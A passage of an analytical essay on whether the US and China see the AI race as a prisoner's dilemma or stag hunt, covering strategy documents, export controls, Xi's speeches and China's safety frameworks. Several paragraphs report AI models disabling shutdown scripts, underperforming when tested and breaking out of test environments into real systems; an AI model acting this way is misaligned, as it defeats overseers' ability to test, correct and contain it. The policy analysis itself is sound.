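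Some of the alarm concerned other dangers. President Zelenskyy of Ukraine spoke that week about AI making decisions on the battlefield, which does not require a frontier model. Pakistan returned to the subject in the Council in November, and Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that the country's envoy wanted humans to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Stan's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (2026) reports that Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, had warned in July against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) summarises her concern as the technology falling into the wrong hands. A country can fear such misuse without wanting to slow down.

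The alarm of these governments is relevant to the United States and China in one respect. After September 2026, neither country's government could plausibly be unaware of the argument that frontier AI might escape control. Their representatives were in the chamber when the heads of two leading American AI companies made it, so if either government now leaves loss of control out of its strategy, it does so by choice.

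Britain is the most instructive of the bystanders because its government employs people who test frontier models. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree on the core principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript that shows where at least part of his concern came from. Burnham read to the committee from a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute, the renamed body that Britain launched at the time of Bletchley. Its staff had advised him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, and they did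 not rule out AI that builds more capable AI with no human involvement. Burnham is probably sincere, since he was repeating his own technical advisers in public, but he is also asking other countries to give up a race that Britain is not in a position to win.

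## American strategy documents and statements, 2023 to mid-2026

Both presidents since 2023 have issued strategies calling on the United States to lead the world in AI. They differed over whether the technology could also be dangerous in American hands. Many of these documents order named officials to act, often by a deadline, which makes them better evidence of what the government believes than summit declarations are. But presidents also publish them for voters, companies and Beijing, and put some of the most sensitive orders in classified annexes.

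### Biden's case for leading in order to be safe

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order defines a class of especially worrying models by what they might make possible, and gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two are forms of misuse, but a model that deceives its overseers endangers whoever built it, and in 2023 the most likely builders were American companies. The order also required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. This requirement placed some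 burden on the companies, which is modest evidence that officials took the listed dangers seriously.

Biden's officials wrote that the rapid speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and they did not conclude that anyone should go slower. A government in a stag hunt would see that speed as part of the danger rather than as the reason to lead. They also promised to promote safety principles and actions with other nations, "including our competitors". Sharing principles with China treats a rival as a possible partner in safety, but it is far from an agreement with China to hold back.

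The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned of "deliberate misuse and accidents" and noted that harm could occur without malicious intent. It assigned the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test frontier models before release for dangers including "system autonomy", though companies could choose whether to submit their models. The memorandum also warned against "losing ground to strategic competitors", arguing that if the United States gave up its technological edge, safety, human rights and democratic norms would suffer worldwide.

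This argument turns fear of AI into a reason to race, because if the danger depends on who builds the technology, staying ahead is a safety measure. In the worked example, suppose a government puts the chance of disaster at 20% if its rival races alone or both race, but only 5% if it races alone itself, because it trusts its own engineers. Then racing alone is worth 80, joint restraint 60, a joint race −40 and restraint while the rival races −100, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the government thought its own lone race was as risky as its rival's, the value of racing alone would fall to 20 and the game would be a stag hunt. A government can therefore be very afraid of AI and still be tempted to race if it trusts itself to be careful.

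The memorandum did leave room for talks. It cited the nonproliferation regimes for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents. It also gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy on international norms, with guidance on "engaging with competitors", but that deadline fell a month after Biden left office.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, urged Congress as its top recommendation to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who later became an under secretary of state, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Another, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading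 for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He expected the government to do this through contracts with AI companies.

In these statements, the danger is that China gets AGI first. They describe AGI as something a country acquires, like a bomb, and the commissioners' recommendation does not depend on what China does. The comparison fits in a way the commissioners may not have intended, because American scientists began work on the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, and the project continued after they learned in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme. A government that followed the recommendation exactly would race whatever its rival chose, as in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. However, the commission has no power to spend or build anything, so its report shows what a respectable panel was willing to propose, not government policy.

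### Trump's first year

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed another (Federal Register, 2025), which told officials to review everything done under the old order and to draw up an action plan for American dominance in AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defending the revocation by complaining that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks was objecting to restraint by one side, and he left open whether he would have minded the rules if China had adopted them too.

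*Winning the Race*, the action plan that followed in July 2025, opens with the claim that Americans are competing with other countries for "global dominance" in the technology. Dominance is harder to reconcile with an agreement than safety is, because two countries cannot both have it. If officials meant the word literally, they would place little value on joint restraint, because it would leave neither country dominant.

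The plan does address risk. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists biosecurity, national security assessments, model evaluations, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) among the plan's priorities. The plan's reason for supporting interpretability is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It therefore treats poor control as an obstacle to using AI more widely, and it proposes more research but no slowdown in development.

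Several officials around the plan did not expect AI that might escape control. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". These remarks come closer to the belief that racing is safe than anything in the strategy documents. Krishnan and Sacks describe a contest for customers, in which the winning country runs little risk of being ruined by its own product, and without that risk the game cannot be a stag hunt.

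People abroad read such language too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that its first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In a stag hunt, one side's announcement that it intends to dominate can do harm even if it was written for voters at home, because it weakens the other side's trust.

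The White House's latest strategy, the *2025 National Security Strategy* (November 2025), says little about danger from AI. It puts the country's survival and safety first among its aims, but the threats it lists are all things that other people do to Americans: military attack and hostile foreign influence, including espionage, predatory trade practices, trafficking and propaganda. Epinova's *Artificial Intelligence as National Power*, a brief from a small research institute, interprets the document's limited attention to AI risk as "strategic silence". The silence may not be strategic, because officials who thought loss of control was remote would leave it out anyway.

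### The memorandum and strategy of summer 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's memorandum. Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and told agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". He also required that the systems they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so the White House had evidently considered that AI might misbehave.

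The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. Officials evidently worried about a supplier switching off their AI, as well as about failing to control it themselves.

The White House dropped the instruction to prepare for engaging competitors and instead told the director of national intelligence to gather information on foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. Biden's memorandum sought to build international rules, whereas this instruction treats other countries' rules as a possible threat. Trump also asserted that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", so he apparently expected no restraint from them.

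The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, discusses restraint, but for technologies other than AI. It says "cooperative mutual restraint" can sometimes deny competitors an advantage and save American resources, and cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. It calls on agencies to keep assessing where the United States should compete and where mutual restraint would serve it better, and commits the country to staying ready in case an adversary breaks its word. The only reasons it gives for restraint are cost and advantage. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would think about arms control this way, because a joint race is wasteful and an agreement would be better, but the other side may cheat.

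The strategy discusses AI in a different part, among technologies that might transform security altogether. It acknowledges that reaching AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It says the country must be resilient to such changes, but that this "cannot mean halting technological progress", and it calls for the United States to lead so that a breakthrough does not catch it by surprise. Krishnan, who had worked for the same administration, had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. The administration now listed AGI as a possible threat in a formal strategy, but its policy was still to pursue the lead. Either its officials were thinking mainly of a foreign breakthrough, or they thought the danger from American systems was small compared with the value of leading.

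### Vance on whether the United States could pause

None of these documents covers what the United States would do if its AI began to go wrong. In a May 2025 interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, the newspaper columnist Douthat (2025) asked the vice president a similar question, whether the government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be "getting out of control in some way", short of a science-fiction catastrophe. "I don't know," Vance replied. He explained that part of the arms race was the question of whether China would pause too. If it did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China).

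Vance accepted the premise that AI might get out of control, so his position was not that racing is safe. He had just mentioned reading a paper by Douthat's previous guest, who had predicted imminent disaster. His own worries were that teenagers would prefer chatbots to people, and that there might soon be "no cybersecurity", with bank accounts unsafe and communications satellites failing. He was relaxed about jobs, and agreed that he expected a fairly slow pace of change.

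Vance asked whether China would pause, and did not say that it would refuse. His answer was less definite than either of the ways readers took it, as a rejection of any pause or as a remarkable admission that one was conceivable. He compared pausing alone with continuing to race, and pausing alone is the worse choice in all three games. Douthat did not ask whether Vance would want a pause if China agreed to one, which would have been more revealing.

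Vance named only China's conduct as an obstacle to a pause. A politician who wanted to race regardless could have cited economic growth or military power, or denied that AI would ever need a pause. His answer is therefore slight evidence for a stag hunt rather than deadlock, although blaming a rival is also the easiest way to avoid an awkward question.

His word "enslaved" implies that losing the race could be as bad as the disaster itself. If both are scored at −300, the confidence needed to hold back in the stag hunt row of the worked example rises from 41% to 78%. Someone who sincerely feared both runaway AI and Chinese domination would therefore need much more than a vague promise from Beijing before stopping.

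Vance sounded more confident on conservative radio. In The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he told the host Glenn Beck that the United States was ahead and did not want to bring muskets to a future battlefield against far better Chinese weapons. The two interviews are compatible, since a person can fear losing a race and also doubt that it is safe. Vance had no reason to dwell on that doubt with Beck, whereas Douthat had asked him about it directly.

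### Members of Congress

Some members of Congress have gone further than Vance and described advanced AI as a danger to the United States no matter who builds it. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them for federal testing before deployment, partly to assess the likelihood of loss of control. The bill covers American companies, so its sponsors were clearly thinking of harm from AI built in the United States.

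At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, argued that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, asked the witnesses whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of a superintelligent system that the whole world would then have to deal with.

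Not all of these politicians want to negotiate with China. Eight months before his bill with Blumenthal, Hawley proposed a law to cut American AI off from Chinese research and investment. He may see no contradiction between the two bills. A senator who thinks that AI could harm Americans and that China cannot be trusted can support both testing at home and cutting ties with China, without considering a joint slowdown.

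In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for countries to work together on regulating AI. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Bessent defined safety as a matter of who leads, much as Biden's memorandum had, but the memorandum also mentioned accidents. Sanders was attacked for his words, which makes them better evidence of his own belief than most speeches are. The attack also suggests why colleagues who agreed with him might keep quiet.

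### Chip export controls

Export controls on AI chips are among the most expensive steps Washington has taken to compete with China, so they deserve more weight than speeches. The Biden administration imposed the first sweeping set in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and later extended them to more chips, manufacturing tools and Chinese companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a sharp critique of the policy, puts the damage to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. Even if the estimate is much too high, costs on this scale point to a real fear of falling behind.

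It is much harder to tell from the controls whether the United States also feared its own AI, because slowing a rival helps a state that wants to win the race as well as one that wants time to be careful. The idea has roots in both motives. According to The Cairo Review, researchers first discussed limits on computing power as a way to prevent dangerous uses of AI by anyone, and American policymakers narrowed the target to China in 2021 and 2022.

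The two motives can lead to very different results, as a change to the worked example shows. Suppose chip controls raise a government's chance of winning a joint race from 50% to 80%. A joint race is then worth 70 − 370e, where e is still the chance of disaster when both race. If e is below about 2.7%, this exceeds the 60 from joint restraint, so successful controls can move a government from wanting an agreement to deadlock, where it prefers to race.

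A more fearful government could use the same advantage differently. In the stag hunt row, d, the chance of disaster if one side races alone, is 20% and e is 30%. With the controls in place, a joint race is worth −41. If the controls slowed the rival so much that the government could hold back alone and still come first half the time, holding back alone would be worth −40 instead of −100. The government would then lose nothing by holding back, even if its rival raced, so it could use its lead to work on safety without waiting for a treaty.

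A stag hunt player that is buying time can be identified by its use of that time. The nearest example in the official record is a sentence in the 2024 White House memorandum crediting American leadership with letting like-minded countries work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents. The memorandum did not propose that American developers slow down because they were ahead. Trump's action plan set out to remove regulatory barriers and speed up the building of data centres.

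Trump has also been willing to trade the controls away. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported in December 2025 that he had agreed with Xi Jinping to give up key export controls for a year, after both countries escalated their disputes over tariffs and exports. The agreement suspended a rule that extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms on the government's blacklist. Like the H200 sales, this concession casts doubt on how much he feared coming second. He also missed a chance to test whether China would accept restraint on frontier AI, since relief from chip controls is the obvious thing to offer in return. Such an offer would have been a strong sign that he wanted a mutual slowdown.

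### Did companies sell Washington the race?

Transformer argues, with many examples, that AI companies promoted the story of a race with China because it served their interests. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that new rules could leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety testing would give China the lead. OpenAI's submission to the 2025 action plan mentioned China more than thirty times and cited it in support of every policy the company wanted, from faster data centre construction to looser copyright. The day after Trump's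 inauguration, the head of Scale AI, a military contractor, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War".

Officials had their own reasons to talk of a race, so their statements were not simply a product of lobbying. China's government published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles noticed at once. The October 2022 export controls hurt Nvidia and other large chip firms. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tightening them. Companies that wanted a race in order to sell more would not have designed that policy. Its designers included Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford before he worked in the White House.

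The dispute is partly about who counts as industry. Transformer points out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's officials and had close links with Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also funds Transformer, as the essay discloses. The ideas that reached the White House through these organisations were that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. The people promoting these ideas had motives besides sales. Trump's advisers came from a different circle, around Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, and many of them dropped the ideas about AGI but kept the idea of a race.

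The source of a belief does not settle whether officials hold it, and Biden's officials made considerable sacrifices to act on theirs. The lobbying matters more for what the officials left out, because a company seeking contracts or lighter rules has good reason to mention the danger of China winning and little reason to mention the danger of its own product. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has talked about both dangers. According to The Cairo Review, he warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He now argues for tighter chip controls so that China does not build powerful AI first.

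## Chinese leaders' speeches and AI safety frameworks

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. Chinese leaders have since repeated the demand for human control, often while complaining about American restrictions on technology. Their exact wording matters because ministries and committees copy it into plans and standards.

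### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

China announced its first general position on AI in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In a sentence about making AI explainable and traceable, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also claims an equal right for every country to develop AI and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This was an obvious reference to the United States, which had imposed its first sweeping chip controls a year earlier.

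In April 2025 Xi Jinping addressed the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, at its first study session on AI since 2018. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the state media summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (CSET, 2025). Xi said China had to make breakthroughs in basic theory and master high-end chips to "win superiority in the field of AI". He asked for support through taxation, government procurement and finance. Near the end he said that AI also brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

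These were instructions to subordinates, like American executive orders, although the state news agency chose what to publish. They show that "control" has two meanings in Chinese policy. Xi wanted "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreigners cannot cut off. A few paragraphs later, he wanted AI itself to be controllable. Counting mentions of control in Chinese documents will therefore mix up the two meanings.

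Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) has thirteen points, mostly about infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. In the tenth, on security governance, the plan calls for risk testing, shared information about threats and research on making AI easier to interpret. It aims to prevent misuse and does not mention AI escaping control. The fourth point calls on countries to build data centres and computing power faster.

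### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi went further on 17 July 2026 in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026). In the second of his four main points, he said that governments should take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked them to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls. Near the end he spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

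In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised loss of control in January, but about future technologies in general. She doubts that Chinese leaders necessarily mean the same thing by the term as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment and power.

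Xi's speech used the phrase "secondary risks." Two months later, Chinese standards writers published a document that used the same term for a category that includes AI breaking away from human control. The category also includes unemployment and ethical problems, so Xi's speechwriters may have had only those in mind. But the officials who turned his words into technical guidance took them to cover loss of control over AI.

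Xi did not call the pace of AI development dangerous. MIRI's memo joins two of his sentences, which makes AI's "staggering speed" look like his reason for wanting measures against loss of control. In the full speech, he gives the speed as a reason to develop AI "for the positive, for good and for humanity", and mentions loss of control in the next sentence, which is about oversight. He may have meant to connect the two, since the sentences are adjacent, but the shortened quotation makes the connection look firmer than it is. Earlier in the speech, he compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

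Xi also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year before, had been set up in Shanghai. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised to let 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. None of this involves limits on frontier models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees the organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to bring the developing world onto Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is making progress. An organization of this kind could one day host an agreement on dangerous AI, but its founders have given it other work.

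### Ding Xuexiang on disorderly competition

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo's seven-man Standing Committee, made the clearest statement by a Chinese leader that competition itself is dangerous. He was answering a question on AI at Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office and eighteen months before Xi's speech. In the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he warned that if countries descended into "a disorderly competition", it would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. Ding added that China would not "engage in excessive international competition", and he wanted the United Nations to lead on AI as it had on nuclear safety and biosecurity.

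MIRI quotes a different English version, from a video of the session, in which Ding speaks of allowing "this reckless competition among countries to continue". In this version the competition is already under way and is described with a harsher word, whereas the written account presents it only as a possibility. The interpreter may have introduced the difference, and the government issued the milder text under its own name.

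"Disorderly competition" is also a stock phrase in Chinese economic policy. In August 2025 an official of the state planning agency promised to avoid it in AI (Fortune, 2025), and he was referring to provinces wasting money on duplicate projects. Ding was plainly talking about countries, since his subject was global governance, but he did not say what danger he meant by the rhino. It could be an AI disaster, a split into rival technical blocs, or ruinous spending.

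Ding comes closer than any other Chinese leader to answering the second of the four questions to ask of any document, whether haste makes the harm worse. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did, because in his account China was not competing excessively. He was also addressing investors and foreign leaders, who would have liked to hear that China was the calm one. China gave up nothing by making the remark, which implied that any recklessness was American.

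Ding made another comparison, in which safety makes faster development possible, that fits the rest of the record better. He said that developing AI is like driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe pressing the gas pedal without a working brake.

### Three versions of the safety framework

The most detailed Chinese writing on loss of control comes from a standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). It has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and enforces censorship, guides the work. The introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), available in its official English text from SESEC, a European standards project, describes the framework as a way to carry out the 2023 initiative and build international consensus.

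The warnings in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework have become more concrete each year. China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese political language, noticed that the first version already considered AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from people. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares the first version with the second. TC260 published the third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in 2026.

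| Version | Loss of control as the drafters describe it | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | AI obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control | In the future; cannot be ruled out |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same, after a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence | In the future, perhaps abruptly |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models resist shutdown, hide abilities from testers and break into outside systems; self-improvement might outrun human control | The misbehaviour has already happened in some models |

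Version 2.0 added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe its proposed remedies in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. These include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a rule that people keep the final decision at critical stages. They also found new warnings that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI. A law professor who wrote an official explainer counted both loss of control and this kind of misuse as existential risks.

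Version 3.0 treats some of the danger as already present. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, or deliberately underperformed when they noticed they were being tested. It also cites models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. The preface says that AI now shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then does the same. The preface concludes by calling for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control.

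This open question about speed comes closer than Xi did to treating haste as part of the danger. The document then calls for work on consensus rules for catastrophic risks and for timely measures against anything that threatens human survival, but not for slower development.

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the framework "not mandatory" but expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. That is plausible, because work on standards followed the earlier versions. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and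 other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

Several organizations drafted Framework 3.0. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's announcement, lists two research and technical bodies close to the regulator among them, along with unnamed companies and institutes. Alibaba and Huawei had helped with version 2.0. Framework 3.0 repeats Xi's Shanghai wording on monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control almost exactly. It is a fair guide to what China's technical advisers think and to what its leaders allow them to publish, but it does not require anyone to slow a training run.

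### Worried, with innovation first

In its opening principles, version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation "the first priority" (第一要务), a few lines after warning that AI might outrun human control. The same sentence makes preventing risk the framework's starting point and goal. Both statements can be sincere if the drafters believe that AI safety depends more on good controls than on a slower pace.

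If an official thinks careless development carries a 20% chance of disaster when one country races alone and 30% when both race, the worked example is a stag hunt, in which each country has a selfish reason to stop if the other stops. If the official also thinks that testing, circuit breakers and limits on what agents may do would cut those risks to 5% and 10% without slowing anyone down, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The official still worries about AI and wants to spend money on safeguards, but no longer has a selfish reason to stop if the rival does. Biden's officials reached a similar position by trusting American developers to be careful.

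Chinese specialists who take the danger seriously often write this way. Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, spoke at a conference on large models in November 2026. According to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), he argued that an AI agent can be a threat without being conscious, because if its goal outweighs its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it. He blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results, for weakening those constraints. Fang proposed four limits. AI may plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it may not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, set up a loop for acquiring ever more resources, or extend its own permissions. He accepts even recursive self-improvement if a person approves it.

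Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under China's industry ministry, is less confident in add-on safeguards. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of general AI do we need?"), published in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Fan (2026) points out that models may disguise their behaviour when they detect monitoring, and that attackers need only one path the defenders missed. He wants control built into a system's structure, and he rejects general AI that is "out of control in governance". But he also thinks people who call for a pause are wrong to argue about how far and how fast to push capability before asking whether anyone can observe, trace and constrain the result. Taken literally, his condition could halt a project that failed it, but he proposes no such test for any actual model.

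Another possible explanation for the framework's endorsement of both safety and innovation is political routine. Officials in every Chinese ministry have orders to promote development, and a standards committee that left innovation out would be making a political statement. If so, the standard reference to innovation is little evidence of how the committee would choose if safety and growth conflicted.

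### The case that Beijing would accept restraint

People who believe that China would join a mutual slowdown have more to cite than they did in 2023, including the Party's own press as well as the speeches and frameworks. In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a long essay on AI governance, and its website followed with a shorter version. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It says that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival, and that no single country can manage such risks alone.

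jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own opinion and not as a change of policy. It also contains no call to slow down.

The Party has its own reason to fear runaway AI, separate from the concerns of Western researchers. It does not tolerate independent centres of power, and Sheehan and Singer observe that AI outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. They think version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, and a week later China took a different, vaguer proposal to the United Nations. If version 2.0 was meant for a domestic audience, its writers had less reason to exaggerate their worries.

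The alarm in these texts is probably real, but the evidence that it leads to restraint is much weaker. Writing on the *Qiushi* website a week after Xi's Shanghai speech, Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the Hugging Face break-in in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). He cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, gave the opposing view, and concluded that more and more people consider the risk real. He still argued that the world must "by no means" refuse to develop AI, and should speed up its governance along the way. He blamed the American government for leaving safety to the market, and treated the break-in as proof. By September, when American developers were calling for a slower pace, Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering", according to *What happens when Chinese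 AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

A follower in the race may think that the danger mostly faces the leader for now. Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". This reasoning holds if the risk begins at the frontier and the follower's models have not reached it. A government that reasons this way would welcome a pause by the leader but see little need to pause itself. The argument weakens as the gap closes. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

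### Other uses of safety language

Nearly every Chinese text that mentions human control also attacks American restrictions, including the 2023 initiative, Xi's keynote and Zhong's commentary. Framework 3.0 also lists export controls as a safety risk. It accuses "individual countries" of maliciously cutting off the supply of chips, software and tools, in the same chapter that covers poisoned training data and models that deceive their testers. An engineer could defend this, since a sudden loss of supplies can make a system unreliable, but it also conveniently makes a trade complaint look like an AI safety issue.

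Talking about AI safety also brings China diplomatic rewards. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, links the new emphasis on safety to China's progress in AI. In Lu's account, officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that China wants to be seen as a leader, it gains by showing that it shares the worries of scientists and foreign customers. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. China's progress could also have made officials more afraid, because their own country's companies are about to build dangerous systems.

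Sheehan and Singer write that the main purpose of China's mandatory AI regulation so far has been to control politically sensitive content, and that the government still gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice. Some official alarm is about American attackers. In September, for example, the state security minister warned that American models threatened Chinese infrastructure. This fear of misuse by a rival gives China a reason to catch up.

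China's support for open-weight models is the hardest part of its record to reconcile with fear of frontier AI. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and alter them. In Framework 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy afterwards. Xi nevertheless encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in Shanghai. Schaefer attributes this to the popularity of Chinese models abroad and a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She also expects stricter testing before release. Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese models, but can't tell whether the reason would be safety or a wish to keep know-how at home. Beijing has not banned the release of a popular model on safety grounds, which would be strong evidence of fear because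 China would be giving up the benefits of releasing it.

Releasing models openly is just as hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage. A government that expected the first owner of general AI to dominate the world would hardly let its companies give their best work to a rival.

### Is China racing to general AI?

China's government competes in AI, but specialists disagree about whether it is competing for the artificial general intelligence (AGI) that American strategists have in mind.

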